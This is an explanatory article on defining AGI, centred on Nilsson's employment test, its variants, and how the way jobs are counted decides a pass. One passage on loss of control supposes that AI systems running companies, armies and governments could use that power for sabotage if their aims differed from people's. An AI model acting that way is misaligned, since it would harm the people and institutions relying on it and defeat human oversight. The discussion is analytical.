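# Defining AGI by the employment test, and what counts as self-improving AGI

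## Why AGI needs a definition that can be tested

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) whose competence is about as broad as a human's. A chess program can only play chess, but an AGI could also draft a contract, plan a factory's deliveries and learn an unfamiliar trade. Several AI companies say they mean to build one, and in September 2026 the president of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested that it had just done so. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term", as the Hindustan Times noted in *GPT-6 Astra*. Altman's complaint is fair, because much of the argument over whether a system is an AGI has been about what the term means.

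### Where the term came from

The goal of building AGI is older than the term. The computer scientist John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in the proposal for a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which rested on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. The proposal did not define intelligence. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes this to the proposal's practical purpose of raising money. Researchers then worked on particular abilities, such as reasoning or language use, each with its own theory.

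By the late 1990s, AI's most famous successes were machines built for a single task, especially Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that the term "AGI" caught on among researchers who thought the field had lost sight of its original goal (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*). Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took the term as a put-down of everybody else's research.

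The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on future weapons, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, used it for AI systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could do almost any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or built like a brain, as long as they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine or planning a battle. The earliest known definition of AGI was therefore already based largely on the work a system could do.

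The term spread by another route. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The editors passed over "strong AI", partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed to insult the people who built existing systems, and partly because philosophers already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel had doubts about all three words of the new name, partly because no real system is completely general and nobody has a very clear idea of what intelligence is. Legg and a colleague had collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence.

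"Human-level AI" names much the same goal and makes the comparison with people explicit. It also combines how many kinds of task a system can attempt with how well it does them, though the two can vary independently. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, draws this distinction to Musser (2026) in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman but extremely narrow. The first large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous quantities of it, would attempt almost anything, though they were barely articulate.

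### What "as intelligent as a human" leaves open

A system might draft contracts better than most lawyers but be unable to change a tyre. More facts about the system would not help much in deciding whether it is as intelligent as a human, because the question is incomplete. Majumdar (2026) explains in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human" does not specify a level of performance, since people differ in schooling, culture and the tools they have. The paper also notes that there is no agreed list of tasks, rule for combining the scores, or fixed allowance of time and equipment.

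Majumdar treats "this system is an AGI" as incomplete until whoever makes the claim names a family of tasks, a distribution that fixes how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources. One measure of the system's generality is then its average performance over tasks drawn from that distribution. The choice of distribution can determine whether a system passes. Suppose a system scores 0.9 on desk work and 0.2 on manual work, and the pass mark is 0.6. If desk work makes up four-fifths of the tasks, the average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, and the system passes. If manual work makes up four-fifths, the average is 0.34, and the same system fails.

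Majumdar concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and no basis for a theory. That may be right about theory, but a practical definition can still use such a comparison. It settles cases well enough once someone has specified the details and other people have agreed to them.

Without an agreed definition, evidence does little to settle whether a system is AGI. In 2023 researchers at Microsoft reported "sparks" of AGI in OpenAI's model GPT-4. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the two sides of the dispute that followed largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. The paper likens "general intelligence" to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts. These are terms from politics, art and morality that praise as well as describe, so competent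 speakers go on disputing them whatever the facts turn out to be. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) gives a more mundane explanation, which is that people use different definitions without saying so. On either account, the way forward is to agree on a narrower question before looking at the evidence.

### Operational definitions

An operational definition applies a term to whatever passes an observable test. The physicist Percy Bridgman made the idea famous in 1927. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman's laboratory had reached pressures at which every known gauge broke down, so he wondered what a figure for pressure could mean when no instrument could measure it.

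Psychologists took up the method, and *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts* (Green, 1992) gives the example of anger. Nobody can measure anger directly, so a researcher measures something that tends to go with it, such as the loudness of a person's voice. Two observers with a sound meter will then agree on who is angry, even if they hold different theories of emotion. But they can agree and both be wrong, because they will count a football fan cheering a goal as angry and miss an employee who has gone silent with fury.

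A test is valid if it captures what people meant by the word. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, we can question a test's validity only if the word means more than the test. Someone who held that anger is loudness, for example, could never find the sound meter wrong about anger. Bridgman sometimes wrote as if a concept meant no more than its test, and later admitted that he had gone too far. The psychologists who came after him used operational definitions as provisional tools, open to correction when they gave absurd results, and we should treat a test for AGI the same way.

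We can measure a table's length with a ruler, but the distance to the moon has to be calculated from the travel time of light. Bridgman thought that these are, strictly, two different concepts. He thought it was safe to use the same name for both only if the methods agree wherever both apply. Likewise, if two tests for AGI give opposite results for the same system, then "AGI" refers to two different things.

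The best-known operational test in AI is Alan Turing's. In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the question becomes whether the interrogator errs as often as before. Modern versions usually ask the judge to tell a person from a machine. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) recounts long-standing objections to the test's reliance on deception and its human-centred assumptions. A common complaint is that a machine does well by imitating people, including their weaknesses. A machine that did a year's accounts flawlessly in a second would give itself away, so the test can penalise greater ability. Recent experiments support this complaint.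 In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges talk to a person and a machine at once for up to five minutes. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play an introverted, slangy young person at home on the internet. Without that persona, the figure for the same model fell to 36%. The judges cited style and conversational flow far more often than knowledge or reasoning, and some decided that a participant was human because it had made a mistake. Results also vary with the set-up. When *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) removed the time limit, only one participant mistook a language model for a person, whereas judges in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a Finnish experiment, finished 36 games with 17 right answers, 16 wrong ones and 3 undecided.

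### How an AI system is made and improved

A test for AGI also has to specify what is being tested, because an AI system has several parts. Its core is a model, which consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the arithmetic that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Before training, the parameters are random and the output is meaningless.

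Training sets a model's parameters. A language model is first trained to predict text. The training program feeds in a passage, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts the parameters slightly to make the actual word more probable. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model's predictions reflect grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, since text is hard to predict without them. Developers then usually train the model further on tasks with feedback, which strengthens whatever behaviour scored well.

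The text and the tasks are the data. Compute is the computing operations used to train or run a model, and people also use the word loosely for the chips. Khaama Press's *Nvidia Chief* reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics processors to train GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The algorithm is the method, which includes how the model's arithmetic is arranged and the rule training uses to adjust the parameters. With a better algorithm, developers can get a more capable model from the same data and compute. METR's *AGI* (2025), a briefing from a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, attributes the recent progress of language models both to more compute, data and parameters and to better algorithms. It uses "AI research and development", or AI R&D, for the work of finding and implementing such improvements.

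A model on its own only turns inputs into outputs. The scaffold is the software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions, so that it can, for example, run a program or consult earlier notes. The scaffold can greatly affect performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark test that places an AI system in an unfamiliar game without telling it the rules. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* (Business Standard) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software that let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software, which discarded that reasoning after every move. *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (Live Science) describes the software that kept the reasoning as a layer of scaffolding that rival developers cannot use.

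Anyone who asks whether "GPT-6 Astra" is an AGI therefore has to specify the scaffold. The parts also matter for self-improvement, because a developer can change what goes into the system, by buying more chips or gathering more text, or change how it works, by finding a better training rule or writing a better scaffold.

### Forecasts, thresholds and loss of control

Prominent AI researchers and executives have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and much of the planning to prevent this relies on the terms "AGI" and "self-improving AI".

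Forecasts are the plainest example of why the definition of AGI matters. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about two milestones. The median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which requires employers to put the machines to work. Both dates now look late, since prediction markets had moved to the 2030s by early 2026. But the 69-year gap within one survey shows that "when will AGI arrive?" means little until the speaker picks a milestone. Definitions do not explain every disagreement, however. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, working in the same organisation from the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

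The thresholds in companies' safety frameworks raise the same problem. AI developers promise extra precautions once a model reaches a stated capability, and some of these thresholds concern AI that automates AI R&D. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking is worded in a way that can be tested. As Business Standard describes it, a model crosses the threshold when it can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and build working attacks on them largely by itself. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had crossed it, and restricted the model's most dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users. Outsiders can at least argue about such a judgement with evidence. A promise to take precautions "when we reach AGI" would leave the company to decide afterwards whether the promise had applied. Lawmakers face a similar difficulty. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that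 no regulation could fit all the definitions of AGI.

Arguments about loss of control, where AI systems come to operate beyond human oversight, start from different kinds of AI. One argument concerns AI that replaces human workers. METR uses AGI to mean AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that last for months. If such systems ran large parts of companies, armies and governments, they would have access to power and resources that they could use for sabotage if their aims differed from people's. This argument depends on AI being able to do these jobs, and would hold even if the AI never improved.

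Another argument is that AI could speed up its own development. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and Gubrud, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, likewise expected human-equivalent systems to work as engineers on improving themselves. This argument depends on whether the machine can do AI R&D, not on its skill at accountancy or nursing.

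People talk past each other about AGI when they don't say what kind of machine they mean. Agüera y Arcas holds that AGI came with the first large language models, and in that sense it is reasonable to say that AGI arrived and the world carried on. But that doesn't reassure someone who uses the term to mean a machine that could replace the staff of a ministry.

The arguments about replacement and acceleration need different definitions. The replacement argument uses the employment test, which the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005. Under this test, a machine is an AGI if it could do the jobs that humans ordinarily do for pay. The acceleration argument uses self-improving AGI, a system that meets the chosen criterion for AGI and can also raise its own capabilities by changing how it works, including by building a more capable successor. A system that improves only because it receives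 more data or compute does not meet this definition.

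## What Nilsson's employment test says

Nilsson, of Stanford University, had worked on AI for most of the field's history when he published "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" in *AI Magazine* in 2005. His earlier *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (Nilsson, 1984) had asked whether machines that can reason and perceive would put people out of work. The 2005 essay instead used jobs to define "human-level AI."

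### The claim and the test

The essay's central claim is that if anyone achieved real human-level AI, machines could do most of the tasks that people perform for pay. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes the passage. The reasoning is that "human-level" means able to do what humans can do, and people's jobs are a large and well-documented part of that, so a machine that could not do them would not be human-level.

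This makes the ability to do jobs a necessary condition for human-level AI. A test also needs the converse, that a machine which can do the jobs has human-level intelligence, and this does not follow. Nilsson (2010), in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, a later history of the field, was careful to write that human-level AI implies "(at least)" knowing how to build things that can do what we now pay humans to do. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, states the converse as Nilsson's view, that once an AI makes humans obsolete in most of the practical things they do, we should regard it as having human-level general intelligence. Goertzel points out that this assumes humans are the generally intelligent system we care about. The converse is reasonable for practical purposes, because jobs vary so much that it is hard to name a useful mental ability that none of them needs.

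Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with the employment test. In the passage that Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reprints, AI programs pass if they can "perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". They don't have to seem human. For example, a program that could do a year's accounts in a second would make an excellent accountant, even though its speed would give it away in the Turing test.

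In the same issue of the magazine, Cohen (2005) listed critics' objections to Turing's test in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, including that it was too behavioural, too oriented to language and not grounded in the physical world. The employment test better meets the objections about language and the physical world, since some of the jobs consist of cleaning rooms and washing dishes. But it is just as behavioural as Turing's test, because an employer judges the work regardless of what went on inside the worker.

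Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, two critics of the Turing test, rejected human-level AI as a goal. As Nilsson recounts, they argued that programs already beat people at many things, that aeroplanes fly without copying birds, and that there is no shortage of human minds. Nilsson replied that employers will always want machines that cost less than people, however many people there are, and that scientists will keep building models of the brain to understand it. The aeroplane argument does little to weaken the employment test, because a machine can do a job in a way that no human would.

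### The list of jobs and the measure of progress

Nilsson had a wide range of work in mind. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) gives a sample of 22 job titles from America's Job Bank, which he says listed more than 1,500. The sample includes computer programmer, paralegal, proofreader, financial examiner, geographer, and marriage and family counsellor, as well as dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide, small engine repairer and hand packer. More than a third of the titles are mainly manual, so software without a body could not pass the test. About a decade later, in *The Future of Work*, Nilsson still described his goal as automating every task that humans can perform, "cognitive as well as physical".

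Nilsson expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all those jobs. He answered by asking what they thought "human-level AI" meant, since humans already do them all. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to claim human-level AI based on an easier test. But it treats what humans can do collectively as what one human can do, which leads to the complaint that no single person could pass.

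Unpaid work is missing from the list. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) criticises Nilsson for counting only visible, paid jobs and ignoring the unseen, usually unpaid digital tasks that people do and AI systems depend on. The criticism matters most where a machine appears to do a job alone but relies on hidden human work. A fair tester would count that work as the people's and not credit it to the machine.

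Nilsson suggested measuring progress towards human-level AI as the fraction of jobs on a list that machines can do acceptably. If machines could do only the work of the programmer, paralegal, proofreader, financial examiner, receptionist and meeting planner in Nilsson's sample of 22 jobs, the score would be 6/22, or about 27%. Researchers can use this measure to track progress for decades before any machine passes the test.

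Popular summaries sometimes omit Nilsson's list of jobs. In 2022, Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* described the test as a machine performing "an economically important job" at least as well as the humans who do it. A welding robot in a car factory would pass that version. Nilsson's criterion is demanding mainly because it covers so many jobs at once.

### From doing the jobs to being able to do them

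Nilsson changed his criterion in the course of his essay. Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes both versions in his 2013 essay *What is AGI?* Nilsson first required AI programs to perform the jobs. He then wrote that we could set aside whether anyone had automated them, and test instead "whether or not we have the capability to automate them". Part of his reason was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as making buggy whips did when cars replaced horse-drawn carriages.

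Disappearing jobs would distort a count of the jobs machines actually do. Suppose a list has 100 jobs and machines do 20 of them. If 20 of the other jobs then vanish because nobody wants the product, machines do 20 of the remaining 80, and the score rises from 20% to 25% although no machine has improved. Keeping the vanished jobs on the list as "not automated" would also distort the count, because the score could then never reach 100%. Counting the jobs machines *could* do avoids both problems, because whether a machine could make buggy whips doesn't depend on whether anyone still buys them.

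There are other reasons to measure what AI can do rather than count the jobs it has automated. OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* separates what AI will be able to do from what people will allow it to do. Machines may one day be able to do most of a physician's tasks but never do them, because of ethical objections or public pressure. A count of automated jobs would then partly reflect medical law. It would also reflect wages, since an employer with cheap staff has little reason to buy a machine.

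The drawback is that people can claim a capability more easily than they can show it. The psychologist Phillip Ackerman observes that a processor and a robot arm have enormous "potential" to do human jobs, but can do very little until somebody writes the software. This potential is useless for judging what a system can do today. Nilsson's change therefore makes most sense if "capability" means that the machine does the work when somebody tries it out, whether or not anybody hires it.

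The second version also tests the machine's makers rather than the machine. "We" have the capability to automate a job if engineers know how to build something that does it. Taken literally, this means a country could pass the employment test with designs for a thousand different machines, even if it had built none of them.

### One system that can be taught any job

In his 2005 essay, Nilsson argues for building "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a special-purpose system for each kind of work. Such a system would start with "minimal, although extensive" abilities, including the ability to improve by learning, and would learn a specific job afterwards.

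Nilsson had argued for generality since at least 1995, when he complained in *Eye on the Prize* that AI had drifted from its original goal of general problem-solving towards "performance programs", each competent in one speciality. He wanted to keep these programs for a general system to use as tools, as people do, and he called systems that could learn to use tools this way "habile". An accountant, for example, does not need to be good at long division if they have a calculator and know when to use it.

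In 1996 Nilsson posed a challenge, which he repeats in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, to build a robot that could run errands in an ordinary office building. The robot would have to do, or learn to do, any task that people could reasonably expect of a machine with its sensors and limbs, and work for a year without going back to the factory for reprogramming. Nilsson did not think the builders could foresee every task, so he thought special-purpose programs would not be enough and the robot would have to plan and learn for itself. Most jobs involve some tasks that no one foresaw. A hotel manager, for example, may have to deal with a burst pipe, a missing guest or a new tax form, none of which is in the job description.

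Nilsson also thought that education was the most likely route to human-level AI. He agreed with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a learning system needs a series of increasingly difficult problems, and he linked this to Turing's suggestion of building a program like a child's mind and then teaching it. He judged that the alternatives, building in advanced abilities from the start or simulating evolution, had so far produced useful tools but not human-level AI. This argument has held up less well than the one about unforeseen tasks. Language models have become far more general than the programs of 2010 mostly by learning to predict text, with no child-like stage.

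### Whether a bundle of narrow programs could pass

Muehlhauser describes a hard case for any definition of AGI, in which a team combines many of the best narrow programs into one system, the "Kludge AI". It is terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few. That alone does not disqualify it, because individual people are also bad or mediocre at most things and much better at a few. The Kludge AI might show something like the correlations between abilities that psychologists find in IQ tests, since more hardware would improve many of its programs at once. But it would not necessarily be able to solve an arbitrary new problem, or use what it had learned in one field to do better in another. Muehlhauser concludes that it lacks general intelligence.

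The Kludge AI in its current form would fail the employment test because it is terrible at most tasks. But if the team added a program for every job in America's Job Bank, the enlarged bundle would score 100%, and nothing in Nilsson's criterion would exclude it. The team would not even have to join the programs together, because the measure of progress counts the jobs that "machines", in the plural, can do. A dishwashing machine and a proofreading program would each add a job to the total. Nilsson recommends a single educable system as a way to reach the goal, but the test does not require one.

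A defender could answer that nobody could build such a bundle, since jobs involve too many surprises for narrow programs. But people have wrongly thought before that a task was beyond narrow programs. Muehlhauser recalls that Allen Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to reach "the core of human intellectual endeavor". I. J. Good still thought in 1976 that a program of grandmaster strength would bring AI very close to ultra-intelligence. The chess machines that were eventually built could only play chess. Muehlhauser adds that in the 1960s he might have taken a self-driving car for a sign of AGI, but Google built one with what he calls "cheats", such as detailed road maps made in advance.

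But an occupation is much broader than chess, and the team would need to find a shortcut for each of more than 1,500 occupations. A score of 100% would therefore be good evidence of generality, even though the test does not require it. A low score is much weaker evidence, because 20% could come from one system that is a fifth of the way to doing everything or from 300 unrelated products that will never do anything else.

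Language models complicate the matter, because each is a single system that learned many skills by one method. Goertzel called the models of mid-2023 "closed-scope" because, although they covered more ground than any individual person, he thought they were tied to the kinds of task found on the internet. He did not think incremental improvements would turn them into human-level AGI. Yet he conceded that a version with a somewhat better grasp of reality, connected to suitable interfaces and machinery, could come quite close to human-level AGI by Nilsson's criterion. So in his view, a system could come close to passing the employment test and still lack the open-ended intelligence that people have.

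One remedy is to add a job that is not on the list. The testers would choose it after the developers had finished, give the system the training a human newcomer would get, and see whether it could do the work. A bundle of narrow programs would fail unless engineers wrote another program for that job. The added job would test how efficiently a system learns, which the original test leaves out and some researchers treat as the real measure of intelligence.

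How much the remedy matters depends on the purpose of the definition. If the worry is that machines could replace people in every important job, a bundle of programs that did every job would be as worrying as a single mind. The two would differ when the work changed and the bundle needed new programs. Even then, the bundle might be able to write them itself, since "computer programmer" is one of the jobs on Nilsson's list.

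### How AGI researchers took up the test

The employment test entered AGI research as a goal. The paper by Adams and colleagues grew out of a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee, where researchers tried to draw a roadmap to human-level AGI but found they had no clear starting point or common target. They thought human intelligence was so varied that a complete, fine-grained measure of it was practically impossible. The best they could agree on was a "pragmatic, high-level goal", and they used Nilsson's statement as that goal.

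Adams and colleagues also added a requirement that Nilsson's test lacks. Their list of requirements for an AGI begins with the ability to take on new tasks without anyone reprogramming it. The system's structure may change, even dramatically, so long as the system makes the changes itself. Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, fell far short of this. To move it into insurance or call-centre work, engineers would have had to rewrite much of the software and people would have had to score the relevant data. They compared this to performing brain surgery on a person before every new kind of task.

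They based their route to the goal on child development. Their milestones include learning to play unfamiliar video games, taking part in a preschool and working through a school reading curriculum, none of which is a job. This fits Nilsson's idea of a system that is educated before it learns a trade, but they did not use the fraction of jobs machines can do to measure progress along the way.

MIRI's essay compares the employment test with three other operational definitions of AGI, and puts the four in what seemed to Muehlhauser to be increasing order of difficulty:

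- A version of the Turing test based on the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition. A program would have to convince half the judges that it was human in a 30-minute conversation that included sound and pictures.
- The coffee test. A robot goes into an average American house and works out how to make coffee, which includes finding the machine, the coffee and the right buttons. The idea came from Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, who predicted in 2007 that nobody would ever build such a robot.
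- The robot college student test, which Goertzel proposed. A robot enrols at a university, takes classes in the same way as the human students and gets a degree.
- Nilsson's employment test.

The order of the first three is open to doubt, because making coffee may well be harder for a machine than earning a degree, even though people find it easier. The case for putting the employment test last is stronger, because its list of jobs covers much of what the coffee and college tests require. Foresight Institute noted that a housekeeping cleaner's job includes the coffee test, and geographers and counsellors usually need a degree. Muehlhauser leaned towards the employment test as his working definition, but expected to replace it within 20 years as AGI drew nearer. Others have since used fewer jobs. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, for instance, picked just two kinds of real work to make the idea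 of an AGI concrete.

### An exam for every job

Nilsson did not specify how to find out whether a machine can do a job "acceptably". Muehlhauser suggested making the test more exact by drawing up a fixed list of economically important jobs, setting a vocational exam for each, and having the machine take all the exams. For a lorry driver, the exam could be the written and driving tests for an American commercial licence. Everyone would then know in advance what a machine had to do to pass, and testers who disagreed about the nature of intelligence could still agree on the result.

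The weakness of this version is that people design exams for people. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, warns that human educational and vocational tests can give misleading results when AI takes them, because they are meant to distinguish between people or to judge whether a human candidate is fit for something. Examiners assume that human candidates already have many abilities. Nobody checks whether a candidate for a lorry licence can recognise a child in a Halloween costume, since every candidate can, but a machine might pass the exam without that ability. Published exams would also help the builders of a Kludge AI, who could write one program per exam and ignore whatever the exams left out. Trial periods in the actual job would be slower and more expensive, but much harder to pass this way.

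Muehlhauser admitted that his version looked a bit unfair, because he doubted that any one person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. But he argued that many unusually skilled people could probably pass all or nearly all of them if they had an entire lifetime to train for each. On this view, they mostly lack time. An AGI would have a near-perfect memory, think faster and need no sleep, so it should be able to train itself in all the skills much more quickly.

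The reply assumes that the machine is fast as well as general. A machine that learned as well and as quickly as a person would have human-level intelligence by any ordinary standard, but like a person, it would run out of time to learn every job. Nilsson, however, wanted a system that could learn "any of the thousands of jobs", which is a weaker demand than having learned all of them. Testers could pick a job at random, allow the usual period of training, and repeat the trial with fresh copies of the system and different jobs. Many people would do well under those rules, and a machine would not need superhuman speed to match them.

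If a single machine must be able to do every job, the standard is well above what any human can meet. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, notes that a machine at least as good as people at every skill would in practice be far better than them at many, and might seem "very super-human" rather than "human-level". A machine could surpass people at most kinds of work and still fail the test because it couldn't do a few jobs, such as roofing or marriage counselling.

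## Choices that decide what counts as a pass

Nilsson asked for machines that could acceptably do the jobs people do for pay. Two testers who accept this test could still reach opposite verdicts on the same machine if one of them excludes manual work or expects the standard of a top professional. The employment test is therefore a family of tests, which includes most job-based definitions of AGI. These definitions differ in which jobs they cover, how well the machine must do them and under what conditions it works.

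### Which jobs, and how to count them

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is easier than Nilsson's test because the system needs to do only most of the work, but harder because it has to beat people rather than match them. A tester could measure "most" by occupations, workers or wages, and the choice can determine whether a system passes.

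Suppose a town has 100 workers in five occupations, and someone tries one AI system in all five. The system's success rate in an occupation is the share of ordinary assignments that it completes at least as well as the town's workers do.

| Occupation | Workers | Yearly wage | Total wages | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | 40 | $30,000 | $1.2m | 10% |
| Home health aide | 25 | $32,000 | $0.8m | 30% |
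| Bookkeeper | 15 | $60,000 | $0.9m | 95% |
| Programmer | 15 | $140,000 | $2.1m | 90% |
| Marriage counsellor | 5 | $80,000 | $0.4m | 60% |

In this example, the system can do a job if its success rate is at least 80%, and it passes the test if it can do more than half of the work. It can do two of the jobs, bookkeeping and programming.

| What the tester counts | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
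| Occupations | 2 of 5 = 40% | Fail |
| Workers | 30 of 100 = 30% | Fail |
| Wages | $3.0m of $5.4m = 56% | Pass |
| Occupations, manual jobs left out | 2 of 3 = 67% | Pass |
| Workers, manual jobs left out | 30 of 35 = 86% | Pass |
| Wages, manual jobs left out | $3.0m of $3.4m = 88% | Pass |

If the test required every job, the system would fail even with the manual jobs left out, because of the five marriage counsellors.

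Nilsson's own measure of progress counts occupations, so five counsellors carry the same weight as forty cleaners. The score also depends on how finely the list divides the work. If the town's statistician split "programmer" into web, database and games programmers, and the system did equally well at each, the score would rise from 2 of 5 to 4 of 7, or 57%, and the system would pass. Counting workers avoids this problem and is the natural choice for finding out how many people a machine could replace.

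Wages come closest to the charter's phrase "economically valuable", but they are unstable. Once a machine keeps the town's books for a few dollars, bookkeepers' wages will fall and bookkeeping will make up a smaller share of total wages, so the system's score would drop because it had succeeded. A tester who counts wages should use those from before the machine arrived, for much the same reason that Nilsson stopped counting vanished jobs.

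"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024, also cited as *Position*) supports the charter's focus on what a system can do rather than how it does it, but objects that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear price. Economic measures might capture these abilities indirectly, since creative people sell books and emotional intelligence helps a chief executive, but it is unclear whether they capture all of them. The employment test has the same gap wherever it counts only paid work.

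### Physical work

Leaving out manual jobs changed the verdict on the town's system more than any other choice. Nilsson included them, but most newer definitions don't. Morris and colleagues argue that the ability to do physical tasks makes a system more general but should not be a requirement, partly because robots lag behind software. They concede that some mental tasks may need knowledge of the world that a system can only get through a body.

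The charter does not mention physical work. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI did not mean to include it, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. That is weak evidence about a text from 2018, and physical jobs such as roofing and nursing are economically valuable. The researcher Ajeya Cotra is more explicit, defining a "virtual professional" as a program that can do most remote jobs. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, lists this term among the alternatives to AGI.

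An employment test can reasonably leave out manual work if the worry is AI systems running ministries and banks, since these organisations work largely through documents, calls and decisions. Leaving it out makes less sense if the question is whether machines could keep an economy going without people, because the machines would have to repair power stations and build data centres.

### Whole jobs or separate tasks

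Most jobs mix physical and mental tasks, so a tester may prefer to count tasks. A home health aide, for example, lifts patients but also keeps notes and arranges visits. If the town's tester averaged the system's success rates across the five occupations, weighting each equally, the score would be (10 + 30 + 95 + 90 + 60) ÷ 5 = 57%. The system would pass, although it failed at 40% when the tester counted whole occupations. The difference comes mostly from the counsellors' and aides' work, where the system does some of the assignments but could not replace anyone.

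A job also includes work that a list of tasks tends to miss, such as noticing what needs doing next and remembering what a client said last month. A system could do well on each task when someone has clearly defined it, and still be a poor employee.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) combines the two approaches. The spring 2026 round of the institute's regular survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks. Covering every such occupation makes the definition demanding, but it still allows a system to fall short on up to a tenth of these tasks in each one. If those tasks include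 something an employer cannot do without, such as taking responsibility for a diagnosis, a system could meet the definition without replacing any doctors.

### How good the work has to be

In the town, the system had to complete 80% of assignments as well as the workers did. If employers insisted on 95%, it would no longer count as a programmer, and its score by wages would fall from 56% to 17%.

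The standard also depends on whom the system has to match. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an early example, surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Read literally, this is a very low standard for professions such as surgery, which a typical human cannot do at all. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant a typical member of the profession.

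Morris and colleagues deal with this by comparing the system only with adults who have the skill in question, so that a system's English writing competes with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. They then rate systems on a grid. One side of the grid is generality, which is either narrow (a clearly defined task or set of tasks) or general (a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new ones). The other side is performance:

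- Level 0 is no AI. A calculator program is the narrow example.
- Level 1, "Emerging", is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human.
- Level 2, "Competent", is at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Level 3, "Expert", is at least the 90th percentile.
- Level 4, "Exceptional", is higher still, and Level 5, "Superhuman", outperforms everyone.

To earn a general rating, a system has to reach the level on most of the tasks, not all. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI. These models were already Competent at short essays and simple programming, but not at most other things. People can use the grid to specify which AGI they mean. Morris and colleagues think that Competent AGI, the level of a middling professional, best fits many earlier definitions, while the charter's version is closer to Exceptional AGI, which is two levels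 up and comparable to one of the very best professionals.

The grid does not specify which tasks to include. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without a standard set of tasks, which they leave for later work. They want those tasks to resemble things people value in real life, even when they are harder to score than an ordinary benchmark. They also want a system to pass if it is able to do the tasks, even if it has not been deployed ("potential, not deployment"), as in Nilsson's second version of the employment test.

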